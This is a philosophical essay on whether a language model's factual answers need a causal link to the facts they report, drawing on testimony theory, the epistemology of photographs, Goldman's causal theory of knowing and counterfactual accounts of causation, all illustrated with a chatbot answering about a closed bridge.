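# Does trustworthy AI testimony require a causal link to the facts it reports?

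## The question and the terms it needs

Most of what a person knows about history, science or yesterday's news comes from what other people have said or written. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony. In the broad sense, testimony is a statement that someone offers to a hearer as true, and from which the hearer may learn what it says. A friend's remark about the weather and an encyclopedia entry both count. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also answer factual questions in plain declarative sentences. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe these programs as rivals to search engines for questions that call for synthesis, and ask on what basis anyone should trust the information the programs give. One possible basis is what caused the program to produce a sentence, and whether the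 fact the sentence reports was among those causes.

Suppose a driver asks a chatbot about a bridge and it replies, correctly, "The bridge is closed today." The chatbot could have produced this sentence in at least four ways. In the first, the model relies on patterns in its training text, which the developer collected months ago and which contained many reports of closures on this bridge. In the second, the software around the model fetches the notice that the road authority posted this morning, and the model restates it. In the third, the system receives a live image from a camera above the approach road and reports the closure because the image shows a lowered barrier. In the fourth, the model has no information about the bridge and produces "closed" by chance, when it could as easily have produced "open".

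The driver turns round in all four cases and is glad of it. The cases differ in whether the answer would have changed if the facts had been different. Suppose the repair crew had finished last night. The camera image would show moving traffic, and the description would change with it. The notice would change too, if somebody at the road authority remembered to update it. The answer from memory would stay the same, because nothing that happened last night can affect a model whose training ended months ago. The guess would not depend on whether the repairs were finished.

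*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates the point with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A calibrated assay can support that sentence with logs and reference standards that would expose an error. A model with access only to text can produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but it is produced differently. Reynolds also distinguishes an inherited connection, which a model gets from past practice through its training text, from a live one, through which a present change in the facts can still alter the answer. The bridge answer from memory has at best an inherited connection, while the camera supplies a live one.

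Leonard (2021), in *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, recounts a similar pair of cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Wilma has long known Fred to be a reliable speaker, and Fred tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In one version Fred knows this. In the other he makes it up, which is out of character, and by luck Barney was there anyway. Fred seems equally sincere in both versions, and Wilma listens with equal care. Goldberg concludes that she knows where Barney was only in the first version. If he is right, whether Wilma has knowledge depends partly on something she could not have noticed at the time. The driver is in a similar position, because the chat window may look the same however the chatbot arrived at its answer.

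### Evidence, knowledge and trust by default

Three questions about the chatbot's answer to the driver are easy to confuse. Is the answer evidence that the bridge is closed? Can reading it give the driver knowledge that the bridge is closed? Does the chatbot deserve belief before the driver checks anything about it?

The question about evidence has the weakest requirement. Evidence for a claim is anything that makes the claim more probable, and nobody has to intend it. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that a particular person was there, even if that person didn't mean to leave it. Statements can also be unintended evidence. In *Testimonial knowledge*, Lackey imagines someone who sings "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice. The listener learns from the sound that the singer is a soprano, and would have learned the same from any other words sung in that voice. Similarly,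 when a chatbot writes "I can write French" in good French, the output is excellent evidence for what it states, and the reader doesn't have to take the chatbot's word for it.

Testimony can also occur without evidence. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady defined testifying as, among other things, making a statement that is evidence for what it states. Critics give the example of a speaker who says that humans spontaneously combust all the time, to a hearer who knows the speaker is wildly unreliable on the subject. As Leonard reports the objection, the speaker has testified but has given the hearer no evidence. So showing that a chatbot's output is or isn't testimony would not establish whether it is evidence.

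Suppose Gretchen tells a customer that the bakery is closed. If she knows this, and all goes well, the customer can know it too. Now suppose she has no justification for believing it but says it anyway, and the bakery is in fact closed. According to the transmission view, the customer cannot gain testimonial knowledge, because a speaker can pass on only what the speaker knows. Opponents of this view think that in some cases a hearer can learn from a speaker who does not know. If the transmission view is correct and language models know nothing, then nobody gains testimonial knowledge from a model, although a reader might still infer the truth from its output, as one infers the temperature from a thermometer.

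Testimony can also fail to give knowledge because of the hearer. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin tells him, truthfully and with excellent evidence, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Several philosophers deny that Quinn knows this from Kevin's testimony, because he would have believed Kevin even if he had massive evidence that Kevin was lying. A driver who would accept any sentence from a chatbot has the same problem, even when the camera is working perfectly.

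The main disagreement about trusting testimony by default is between reductionists and non-reductionists. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason not to. Non-reductionists can cite the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel and seems entitled to believe the directions. Reductionists can cite the example of an anonymous blogger, whom it would be gullible to believe just because there is no reason to doubt them.

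Neither camp's case clearly carries over to machines. One ground for default trust, from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, is that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Default trust in a program that learned by predicting text would need some other ground. Reductionists will want a track record, and here an objection to lumping all testimony together applies with some force. A chatbot's record on capital cities shows little about how reliable it is on today's road closures. If the same chatbot answers some questions from memory and others from a fetched notice, a single score for both will mislead.

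Some philosophers deny that machine output is testimony but accept that people can learn from it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, starts with a driver who believes that road number 31 is closed because the car's navigation system announces it. Freiman finds three reasons in the literature for denying that such a device testifies: it has no intentions, nobody can hold it to account as a rational agent, and people can rely on it but cannot trust it in the full sense that allows for betrayal. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman discusses, calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", but grants that a traveller who discovers the recording can still have a basis for believing the train times. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people treat AI statements about facts as testimony but stop doing so when the statements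 concern the system's own inner states.

### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the extended text through the network again.

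Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stage of training, points out that a base model given "What is the capital of Italy?" may well produce another quiz question. In the training text, one quiz question usually follows another. Pretraining measures error only against the text and never compares a sentence with the world. But people wrote much of that text because of how things were, so a great deal of accurate information ends up in the weights. Researchers call it parametric knowledge. "Model memory" is a plainer name for what a model can state without being given a document.

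Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. This takes far less text than pretraining. For OLMo 2, whose developers published its training stages, *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives about 0.6 billion tokens of example dialogues, against 4 trillion in pretraining. Next, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. In the best-known method, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the model toward answers that this network scores highly. For mathematics and programming, they can also use a program to check the result, for instance by running tests on the code.

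People's preferences are an uncertain guide to truth. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reviews an early experiment with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 post-trained on human choices. On tasks where the model had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text at a rate of 21%, against 41% for GPT-3. This improvement is in how the model handles the material it has, and it gives the model no new information about this morning's bridge.

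Retrieval-augmented generation can do that. Software searches a collection of documents and places relevant passages in the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. This is one reason to distinguish a model from a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives ChatGPT as an example of a system, because it combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Türkoğlu describes a small test on the names of world leaders that shows how much the documents can affect the answers. With an index of Wikipedia from 2016, the system named the leaders of 2016 correctly 70% of the time and those of 2018 only 4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the index, the answers changed, even though they had not retrained the part of the system that writes them.

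Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Developers can prompt for it with worked examples, and now also train models to produce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on a coffee bean. In an early test on school mathematics problems, prompting one large model for intermediate steps raised its accuracy from 17.9% to 56.9%. The researchers also found errors in the written steps, and left open whether the steps showed that the network was reasoning. Türkoğlu advises engineers to treat a readable explanation as an aid to inspection and to verify the answer separately.

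### What "causal link" could mean

A causal link is a chain of causes that ends in the report. The chain might begin in several places, so disputes about whether AI testimony needs a causal link can be confused from the start.

The causal link might begin with the fact, as when the closing of the bridge lowers the barrier, the barrier appears in the camera image, and the image shapes the sentence. Šekrst means this kind of link when proposing that a report is testimonial evidence for a state "only if the state figures in the production of the report". The example is a tape recording of someone saying that it is raining. The words may have been sincere and accurate when spoken, but anyone who plays the tape learns nothing about today's weather, because the rain that figures in the tape's history fell on another day. The answer from model memory is much the same, since it was produced partly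 by earlier closures of the bridge and not by today's.

The chain might instead begin with a document. A notice in the model's input can shape the answer whether or not the notice is correct. If the road authority posted it last week and forgot to take it down, the report is causally linked to the notice but not to the present state of the bridge. The reverse can also happen, since a system may fetch an accurate notice and display it beside an answer that the model would have produced from memory anyway.

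The causal chain might instead begin with the reasons the model writes down. Suppose the model writes in its chain of thought that the notice lists the bridge as closed, that the notice carries today's date, and that the bridge is therefore closed. Those steps may have helped produce the answer, or the answer may already have been settled before the model wrote them. Whether this link holds is independent of whether the others do. Steps that rest on a false premise can still help produce an answer, and a camera image can produce an answer even when the written steps have no effect on it.

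The main positions on AI testimony differ over which of these links matter, if any. Šekrst holds that a link from the reported state to the report is necessary for testimonial evidence. Marchal and colleagues hold that reliably tracking the truth is enough for a system's outputs to be justified, even without any grasp of truth or any intention behind them. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that only a speaker who can answer for a claim can testify, so a machine's output gives a reason for belief only where some person vouches for it.

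A bridge that is closed almost every day of the year poses a problem for the first two views. A model that always answers "closed" from memory will nearly always be right, so it passes the reliability test on a loose reading of "reliably", even though today's closure did not affect its answer. Sparrow and Flenady base their position on another case, which they take from the philosopher Robert Brandom, of a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The redness causes the squawk and the parrot is seldom wrong, so a listener may infer that something red is nearby. Brandom still denies that the parrot has made a claim, and Sparrow and Flenady say that AI outputs aren't claims either.

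## Why photographs are stronger evidence than paintings

In the 1870s the railway magnate Leland Stanford wanted to know whether a galloping horse ever has all its hooves off the ground at once. He went to a photographer, Eadweard Muybridge, rather than a painter. Cavedon-Taylor (2021), in *Arrangement and Timing*, explains why this was rational. Muybridge's pictures depended on the horse, whereas a painter would have shown the horse as he saw it or believed it to be, and Stanford was trying to find out whether people saw horses correctly.

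An observer can learn from Stanford's photographs, as from Brandom's parrot, without anyone making a claim. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about why a photograph gives a better reason for belief than a careful painting of the same scene, and the explanation that began the debate is the strangest of those offered.

### Walton's transparency argument

The philosopher Kendall Walton (1984) holds in *Transparent Pictures* that photographs are transparent, meaning that a person who looks at a photograph literally sees the thing in it. On his view, photographs let people see what is past, much as telescopes let them see what is far away. *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (Cohen and Meskin, 2004) quotes his claim that people who look at old family photographs see "our dead relatives themselves".

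The argument starts from counterfactual dependence, meaning that if the scene had been different, the picture would have been different. Had your ancestor smiled instead of frowning, the photograph would show a smile. A conscientious portrait painter would have painted the smile too, so counterfactual dependence alone doesn't distinguish photographs from paintings.

Walton's next premise is that a photograph's dependence on the scene is not mediated by anyone's beliefs. Abell (2010), in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, retells Walton's example of an explorer who returns from the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. Either photographs or sketches might convince us, but with sketches, Walton says, "we rely on the picture maker's belief that there is a dinosaur". An explorer who did not believe in the dinosaur would not have sketched one, but the camera would have recorded it anyway. Even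 if the explorer is honest and a first-rate zoologist, the sketch's accuracy still depends on what the explorer believes.

Gregory Currie, another philosopher of art, calls the photograph's relation to its subject "natural dependence". A painting's dependence on its subject is intentional, because it runs through the painter's mental states. In Currie's example, a hallucinating painter paints the hallucination, while a hallucinating photographer gets a picture of whatever was in front of the lens. Cavedon-Taylor adds the photobomb, in which a stranger or an animal turns up in a picture without the photographer having noticed, an accident with no equivalent in painting.

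The last premise is that people looking at a photograph, as in ordinary vision, confuse things that really do look alike. They might mistake a pear for an apple, but are unlikely to mistake it for a bear. Walton points out, in a passage that *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022) quotes, that in a verbal description a house is easily confused with a horse or a hearse, because the words look alike even though the things don't. Without this premise, a machine that printed verbal descriptions of whatever was in front of it might count as transparent, even though nobody sees a house by reading about it.

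Photographs meet all three conditions. Paintings usually fail the one about belief, so Walton concludes that someone looking at a painting sees only a representation. He allows exceptions for tracings and for doodles people make while thinking of something else. The argument has a gap, because Walton offers these as necessary conditions for transparency, which can rule out paintings but cannot establish that photographs are transparent. Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, objects that Walton's conditions can hold in cases where clearly nobody sees the object.

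### Seeing the object and having evidence about it

Even if Walton is right that people see through photographs, that would not explain why photographs are good evidence. Abell notes that short-sighted and colour-blind people also see things, though their vision can be unreliable. An overexposed photograph may make snow look greenish, but Hopkins expects that Walton would still say we see the snow. Good evidence does not require seeing, either. A Geiger counter gives excellent evidence of radiation, but nobody sees the radiation by reading the dial.

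Walton's claim about seeing could also be too narrow. Yetter Chappell (2018) argues that people can literally see through some paintings, because it makes no difference to seeing whether beliefs come between the viewer and the object. Even if that is correct, photographs would still be stronger evidence than paintings, and Stanford would still have been right to choose Muybridge.

Most critics think Walton's view counts too many things as seeing. Currie and Noël Carroll object that when I see something in the ordinary way, I know roughly where it is in relation to me, and that a photograph doesn't give me this knowledge. Walton replied with the example of a carnation reflected in a series of mirrors. A viewer who doesn't know how many mirrors there are, or how they are angled, has no idea where the flower is. Yet everyone in the dispute agrees that people see things in mirrors, so it seems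 the viewer does see the carnation.

Cohen and Meskin think the objection goes wrong by asking what the viewer believes. Sudden scepticism could destroy my belief that there is a carnation in front of me, but I would still see it. They therefore replace belief with information, which they define, following Fred Dretske, as an objective, non-accidental connection that exists whether or not anyone believes in it. If the carnation moves relative to the viewer, its mirror image changes, even if the viewer is too confused to use the change. If I carry a photograph of my grandmother across the room, her position relative to me changes but the photograph stays the same. On their account, we therefore see things through mirrors but not through photographs.

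They say the same about live video. If someone moved the monitor twenty feet, the image on the screen would not change. By this standard, a person watching a live feed from the camera above the bridge doesn't see the bridge. But the feed still seems to be good evidence that the barrier is down.

### Information without location

Cohen and Meskin reject transparency and explain the value of photographs as evidence in a different way. They distinguish information about how a thing looks from information about where it is relative to the viewer. Eyes and mirrors provide information about looks only when they also provide information about location, because the viewer, the object and any mirror have to be in the right positions. Photographs provide information about looks without information about location. Cohen and Meskin call anything that does this a "spatially agnostic informant".

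A photograph has the practical advantage of letting a detective study a room from another city, even after the owner has repainted it. A mirror would carry more information, but only while the detective was positioned to see the room reflected in it.

Photographs are also fixed in time. Costello (2017), in *What's So New about the “New” Theory of Photography?*, compares a holiday snap of the Eiffel Tower with the image that a pinhole projects onto the wall of a darkened room facing the tower. The projected image changes with the weather, but the snap still shows sunshine. A photograph depends on how the scene was when somebody took it, not on later changes. So the driver needs the current image from the bridge camera, and a print of yesterday's would be of little use.

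Cohen and Meskin see that their account so far also applies to accurate portraits, since a faithful painting carries information about a face but none about where the face is now. They argue that people accept photographs as evidence but hesitate over paintings because viewers sort pictures into types and have beliefs about each type. A viewer usually recognises a photograph as one, and believes that photographs generally carry information about how things looked. Someone looking at a faithful portrait can tell from the canvas that it is a portrait but not that it is faithful, and portraits in general may flatter or invent.

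A later paper, Cohen and Meskin's *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, explains the idea with an example. You want to learn something about a dog called Fido and may ask one person one question. Obvious truth-tellers know the answer, report it honestly, and are easy to identify. Obvious charlatans claim to know, are unreliable, and are just as easy to identify. Ambiguous reporters include some people who know and some who do not, and you cannot tell which are which. Your best choice is an obvious truth-teller. An ambiguous reporter may know the answer, but you have no reason to think so and will not treat what they say as evidence. A faithful portrait is like an ambiguous reporter who does know the answer.

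Cavedon-Taylor objected that this theory combines two incompatible ideas of value. A photograph carries information regardless of its viewers, but whether it belongs to a type they recognise depends entirely on them. He argued that photographs would have epistemic value even in a world where people took them but did not regard them as sources of visual information. Cohen and Meskin agree, but deny that this undermines their theory. A belief can be valuable both because it is justified and because it is true, and they see no reason why a photograph's value should not also have two sources.

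Their reply seems to answer the charge of inconsistency. But the exchange shows that whether a picture is evidence is a separate question from whether the viewer has any reason to treat it as evidence. In the imaginary world, the photographs are evidence, but nobody has a reason to use them as evidence.

Cavedon-Taylor also proposes a simpler difference, that fewer conditions have to go right for a photograph than for a painting. Cohen and Meskin respond by listing what a film photograph requires, from a working shutter to a proper darkroom, and question how anyone could count such conditions. Their objection has merit, but how easily the conditions fail may matter more than how many there are, a view close to Abell's theory.

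### Reliability and richness

Abell uses courtroom sketches to argue that recognised types cannot be the whole explanation. Viewers of television news recognise them as courtroom sketches and believe that they carry information about how people looked, yet news programmes would show photographs if the courts allowed it. Colour negatives are another recognisable type. A negative carries information about an object's colours, since different colours would have produced a different negative. But a lawyer who wanted a jury to know the colour of a coat would show them the print, because the information has to be in a form that people can easily use.

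According to Abell, a picture's value as evidence depends on the reliability of the process that made it and the richness of the picture. Abell measures reliability by starting from a possible situation in which a picture from the process is accurate, and asking how different a situation must be for the same picture to exist when its subject was not as shown. The greater the difference required, the more reliable the process. Richness is the number of features about which the picture carries information in pictorial form. A woman's portrait is rich about her hair if moving a single hair would have changed the portrait, but not if she would have had to be bald to make a difference. Stanford needed reliability on one point and could do without richness, while a detective looking for clues in a picture of a crime scene needs both.

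Paintings usually do worse on each count. A painter adds details one at a time, which takes so long that the scene may change before the work is done. A painter may also intend to mislead, or may lack the skill to paint the scene accurately. Most cameras record the whole scene at once, and they have similar mechanisms that produce accurate pictures of most scenes. Abell insists that this is a contingent fact about technology. Manufacturers could have built cameras that distort, but they mostly didn't, perhaps because they assumed customers wanted accuracy.

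This theory gives belief-independence a smaller role than Walton does. Abell doubts that belief-independence even distinguishes photographs from drawings, since someone who draws by closely following how a thing looks may not be consulting beliefs about it. An experiment with a visual illusion supports this suggestion. People saw discs of equal size that looked unequal because of how they were arranged, but when they reached for the discs, their fingers opened to the correct width. The information guiding their hands was therefore more accurate than their conscious experience, and similar information may guide the hand in drawing.

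Independence from belief removes one source of error, but a picture can still be poor evidence if the rest of the process that produced it is unreliable. An automatic doodle of a crime scene might be independent of the doodler's beliefs and still be useless to the police. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, observes that an AI-generated picture's resemblance to its subject does not depend on the user's beliefs either.

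### Perceptual and testimonial knowledge

Cavedon-Taylor (2013), in *Photographically based knowledge*, explains the advantage of photographs by arguing that they are sources of perceptual knowledge, whereas handmade pictures are sources of testimonial knowledge. Learning from the explorer's sketch that there is a dinosaur would be much like taking the explorer's word for it. This account does not require Walton's claim that people see through photographs, because knowledge from a photograph could depend on the facts in much the way perceptual knowledge does even if looking at a photograph isn't a way of seeing its subject.

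Hopkins gives a fuller account of the likeness to perception. A kind of mental state is factive if states of that kind always match the facts. Seeing that the bus is full is factive, because if the bus is half empty, I only seemed to see that it was full. Hopkins claims that seeing something in a traditional film photograph is also factive when every part of the system works as it should. This requires each stage from the film to the viewer's eye to preserve information and add none. No stage can depend on how somebody thinks things were, because people make mistakes. If a courtroom artist mistakes a woman for a man, the sketch will show a man.

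Hopkins answers the objection that "works as it should" just means "gives an accurate picture" by stating standards for a lens and a shutter that don't mention accuracy. The lens should bring light from the object to a focus, and the shutter should let in enough light to form a pattern on the film. The courtroom artist has no comparable standard, because the only rule that would guarantee a true sketch is to get the facts right.

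Accurate bird illustrations are a good test of the distinction between perceptual and testimonial knowledge. Cohen and Meskin accept that these illustrations may carry the same evidential weight as photographs for birdwatchers, because the illustrations have a distinctive style and birdwatchers believe that pictures in that style are accurate. Cavedon-Taylor's distinction would still make the knowledge gained from them testimonial, because the illustrations depend on the illustrator's beliefs. An illustrator who wrongly believed that a species had yellow legs would draw it with yellow legs.

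Both verdicts can be right, because "testimonial" describes how we acquire knowledge and doesn't imply that the knowledge is inferior. An illustration may even be a better guide than a photograph. Abell points out that a drawing can show the typical features of a kind without the peculiarities of one specimen, and that botanical drawings can emphasize features that would be inconspicuous in a photograph. But a photograph would still be better evidence that a particular bird was in a particular garden on Tuesday.

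Blueprints are harder to classify. Printers originally made them photographically, by shining light through a tracing onto sensitised paper, so the copy depended on the tracing, whatever the printer believed about it. But if a surveyor drew the tracing from an existing house, the lines also depended on the surveyor's measurements and judgement. On Cavedon-Taylor's distinction, a reader of the blueprint would then have perceptual knowledge of the drawing and testimonial knowledge of the house. If an architect drew the tracing for a house not yet built, the house would depend on the plan, and the blueprint would be evidence of what the architect intended. It therefore makes little sense to call a blueprint belief-independent without saying which fact is in question.

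### Staged scenes and photographers' choices

A staged photograph may be as accurate as any other. Abell imagines that somebody took the famous pictures of the first moon landing in a Hollywood studio. They would still be good evidence of what was in front of the camera, which would be a film set. Hopkins mentions a photograph of a lookalike in which a viewer sees a member of the royal family mixing with ordinary people. In both cases the picture depends on the scene in the normal way, but the viewer is mistaken about what the scene was.

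Dretske distinguishes an event's triggering cause from its structuring cause. If a terrorist wires a bomb to a general's car and the general turns the key days later, turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion and the wiring is its structuring cause. Cavedon-Taylor applies this distinction to photography. Pressing the shutter release triggers the photograph and explains why it exists, while the objects in front of the lens structure it and explain what it shows. A street photographer usually leaves the objects alone and chooses the moment. A portrait photographer may arrange every object in the frame, so their intentions shape the scene before the camera records it.

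A staged photograph can give perceptual knowledge of one fact while the viewer relies on somebody's word for another. A picture of a politician at lunch with a criminal shows two people at a table, but the viewer must learn from a caption or some other source whether they met of their own accord and whether either is an actor. Anscomb (2019), in *On the Significance of Automaticity in Image-Making Practices*, rejects Walton's claim that viewers indirectly perceive the subject, and treats such pictures as "perceptual evidence". She argues that whether viewers are entitled to the beliefs they form depends on an image's context as well as its origin. Warburton, in *The photographs worth far more than a thousand words*, likewise describes photographs as traces of some of their causes, and warns that those causes can be tricky to interpret without enough context.

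Choices about focus and printing raise a different difficulty, because they affect the picture and not the scene. Hopkins grants that somebody developing a film may bring out the shadows at the expense of the sunlit areas, but he says this only decides which of the recorded information survives. Supporters of the "new theory" of photography think the traditional account still leaves out too much. Costello reports Dawn Wilson's argument that no photograph exists yet at the moment of exposure. In the "photographic event" that occurs then, film or a sensor records information from a pattern of light. Somebody or something must process that information before there is an image to look at, so Wilson counts processing as part of photography, not as interference with it.

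*The New Theory of Photography* (Abell, Atencia-Linares and colleagues, 2018) discusses two examples that complicate the contrast between photographs and paintings. Lee Friedlander photographed flower stems in vases with so little depth of field that, according to Costello, an extra stem at the back would have appeared only if Friedlander had noticed it and decided to change the focus. In this case, the picture's dependence on the scene passes through the photographer's beliefs. Gerhard Richter made *Betty* by projecting a slide onto canvas, tracing the outlines and painting them in. Dominic Lopes, a leading proponent of the new theory, counts the result as both a photograph and a painting.

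Abell is inclined to agree about *Betty*, and proposes a test that does not mention belief. A photograph must carry information from the photographic event through a type of channel that carries such information effectively. Matching paint to the colours of a projected slide requires judgement, but in general it preserves appearances well. Repainting the picture from memory would fail the test even if the artist had an extraordinary memory, because the test applies to the type of channel. Costello adds that technicians may alter the colours of medical images in ways that break belief-independence and make the important features easier to find. If these cases are sound, a picture can pass through somebody's beliefs and still be excellent evidence, and belief-independence would then be only one way for a process to be reliable.

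Lopes attributes the trustworthiness of some photographs to social norms, which reward accuracy in certain practices and leave artists free in others. Software that makes alteration easy has made this distinction more important. Currie (2011), in *Photography, aesthetics of*, restricts his arguments mainly to unmanipulated images, because manipulation blurs the line between photographs and handmade pictures. Abell distinguishes two kinds of manipulation. Software that systematically shifts colours or shapes keeps the picture dependent on the scene but makes the process less reliable. Retouching pixel by pixel breaks that dependence, so the result is no longer purely photographic, though a viewer may be unable to tell.

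Even an untouched digital photograph may contain something that was not in the light. Some cameras have only one type of colour sensor at each point, and Hopkins describes how their software fills in the missing colours from neighbouring points. In effect, the software estimates which colours are statistically likely. Nobody's beliefs about the scene affect the result, but the colour can still be wrong when every part of the camera is working as designed.

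## Causation, counterfactual dependence and information

Walton compared photographs with paintings by asking how each would have changed if the scene had been different. Cohen and Meskin asked what information a picture carries. Both questions differ from asking what caused the picture. A fact can help cause a report without the report giving anyone knowledge of that fact. Reports can also be excellent evidence of facts that played no part in causing them.

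### Goldman's causal theory of knowing

Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as true belief backed by adequate evidence. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones was in fact driving a rented car and owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but it isn't knowledge.

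Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, argues that Smith lacks knowledge because there is no causal connection between Brown's being in Barcelona and Smith's belief. A letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark would have supplied one. On Goldman's analysis, a person knows that something is so if and only if the fact is causally connected in an "appropriate" way with the person's belief in it. Appropriate connections include perception, memory, and causal chains that the person correctly reconstructs through well-supported inferences. Goldman restricts the analysis to empirical truths, so it does not cover mathematics.

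Testimony fits the theory. A witness sees something happen, comes to believe it and says so. The hearer infers that the witness believes it, and from that belief infers that it happened. To know that it happened, the hearer must also be right about how the statement came about. In Goldman's example, a reporter sends an accurate story to a newspaper, a typographical error reverses its meaning, and a reader who overlooks the word "not" forms a true belief. An unbroken causal chain runs from the event to the reader, but the reader still doesn't know that it happened. By the same standard, a driver who thinks the chatbot read this morning's notice doesn't learn from the chatbot that the bridge is closed if it answered from memory.

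The fact does not have to cause the belief. Suppose a man tells you on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and he goes. The trip cannot have caused your earlier belief, but his intention caused both, and Goldman accepts this as a causal connection of the right kind. If the man instead changes his mind and kidnappers then force him downtown, your belief is still true, but his intention did not cause the trip, so Goldman says you did not know that he would go.

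Suppose strong wind leads the road authority to close the bridge, and a chatbot with access only to a wind gauge answers "closed". The wind caused both the closure and the answer, but the closure did not cause the answer. Šekrst's condition that the reported state must play a part in producing the report therefore rules the answer out as testimonial evidence. Because Goldman's theory allows for common causes, it lets a driver who understands the connection learn from the answer.

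### Fake barns

Goldman gave up the causal requirement in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). In one of the paper's examples, a man called Henry is driving through the countryside and points out a barn, which he sees clearly. But the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and Henry happens to have pointed at a real one. The barn caused his belief through ordinary perception, yet most people who hear the whole story hesitate to say that he knows it is a barn.

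Goldman concludes that a person knows something is true only if they can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant alternative in which it is false. Henry fails this condition because he cannot distinguish a barn from a facade. Causes still matter on this view, because knowledge depends on whether the process that produced the belief would also have kept the person from error in other relevant situations.

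It is hard to say which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asks whether Henry would lack knowledge if the only facsimiles were in Sweden, or if a single one had once existed there. He leaves open whether such questions have correct answers, but is attracted to the view that the meaning of "know" does not settle them.

Suppose, similarly, that all but one of the bridge cameras in a county have frozen on old images, and a driver happens to ask about the bridge whose camera still works. The lowered barrier causes the system's answer in the way the designers intended. But the driver couldn't have told this answer from the outdated ones the system gives about the other bridges. An engineer who traced the causal path behind this answer would find nothing wrong with it.

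### Dependence and backup causes

Goldman's new account relies on what would have happened in other situations, so it needs a way to determine this. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) sets out the standard method, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. If two distinct events both occurred, the second depends on the first if it would not have occurred without the first. The test is whether the second event still happens in the situation most like the actual one in which the first does not. Where chance is involved, the second event depends on the first if its probability would have been much lower without the first. This version is usually needed for language models, since the software often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

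Lewis held that dependence of this kind is enough for causation but that causation can occur without it. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second, who was ready to shoot, sees the first pull the trigger and holds back. The first assassin's action caused the death, but the dictator would have died without it. Lewis handles such cases by defining a cause as the start of a chain in which each step depends on the one before. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin taking aim.

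The model's memory can also serve as a backup for the bridge notice. The system fetches the notice and the model restates it as "closed", but the model would have given the same answer from memory if the notice had been missing. The notice therefore caused the answer even though the answer did not counterfactually depend on it.

If both assassins fire and both bullets would have been fatal, neither is a mere backup. Philosophers call this overdetermination: each of two causes is enough for the effect, so removing either one would not prevent it. Lewis thought people have no clear judgements about such cases and declined to test theories on them. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many other authors treat them as further counterexamples to the claim that causation requires dependence. Goldman had already given another example in a footnote, in which a fifth leg is fitted snugly under a table that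 already stands on four. The new leg helps to hold up the table top, although the table would stand without it.

Dependence on the facts in a single case can also do little to make a report trustworthy. *Censored Vision* describes a scene that sets off a random, one-off mechanism, which happens to give a person a matching visual experience. Other scenes would not have produced matching experiences, so the person is hallucinating, even though the experience is accurate. Lewis proposed that seeing requires a suitable pattern of dependence, in which different scenes would have produced correspondingly different experiences. A camera system would fail this test if it answered "closed" because the image of a lowered barrier made its software malfunction, even if the malfunction would not have occurred with the barrier raised.

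### Sensitivity and safety

Two further conditions apply this kind of reasoning to the person who believes the report. Robert Nozick proposed the first, sensitivity, in 1981: a person knows something by a certain method only if, had it been false, they would not have believed it by that method. The second, safety, requires that the person could not easily have been wrong when forming the belief in the same way. In Ernest Sosa's version, if the person were to believe something, it would be true.

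Sosa's formula is not equivalent to Nozick's, although it is the contrapositive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains this with Lewis's example of a party. It may be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it does not follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away. He might have gone because she was absent.

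The bridge case also shows the difference between sensitivity and safety. On a calm day with no repairs planned, a driver consults a source that always answers "open". The driver's belief that the bridge is open is not sensitive, because the source would have given the same answer if the bridge had been closed. But the belief may well be safe, since the bridge could not easily have been closed that day. A belief based on a stopped clock that happens to show the right time is neither sensitive nor safe, because the person would have formed a false belief if they had looked a few minutes earlier.

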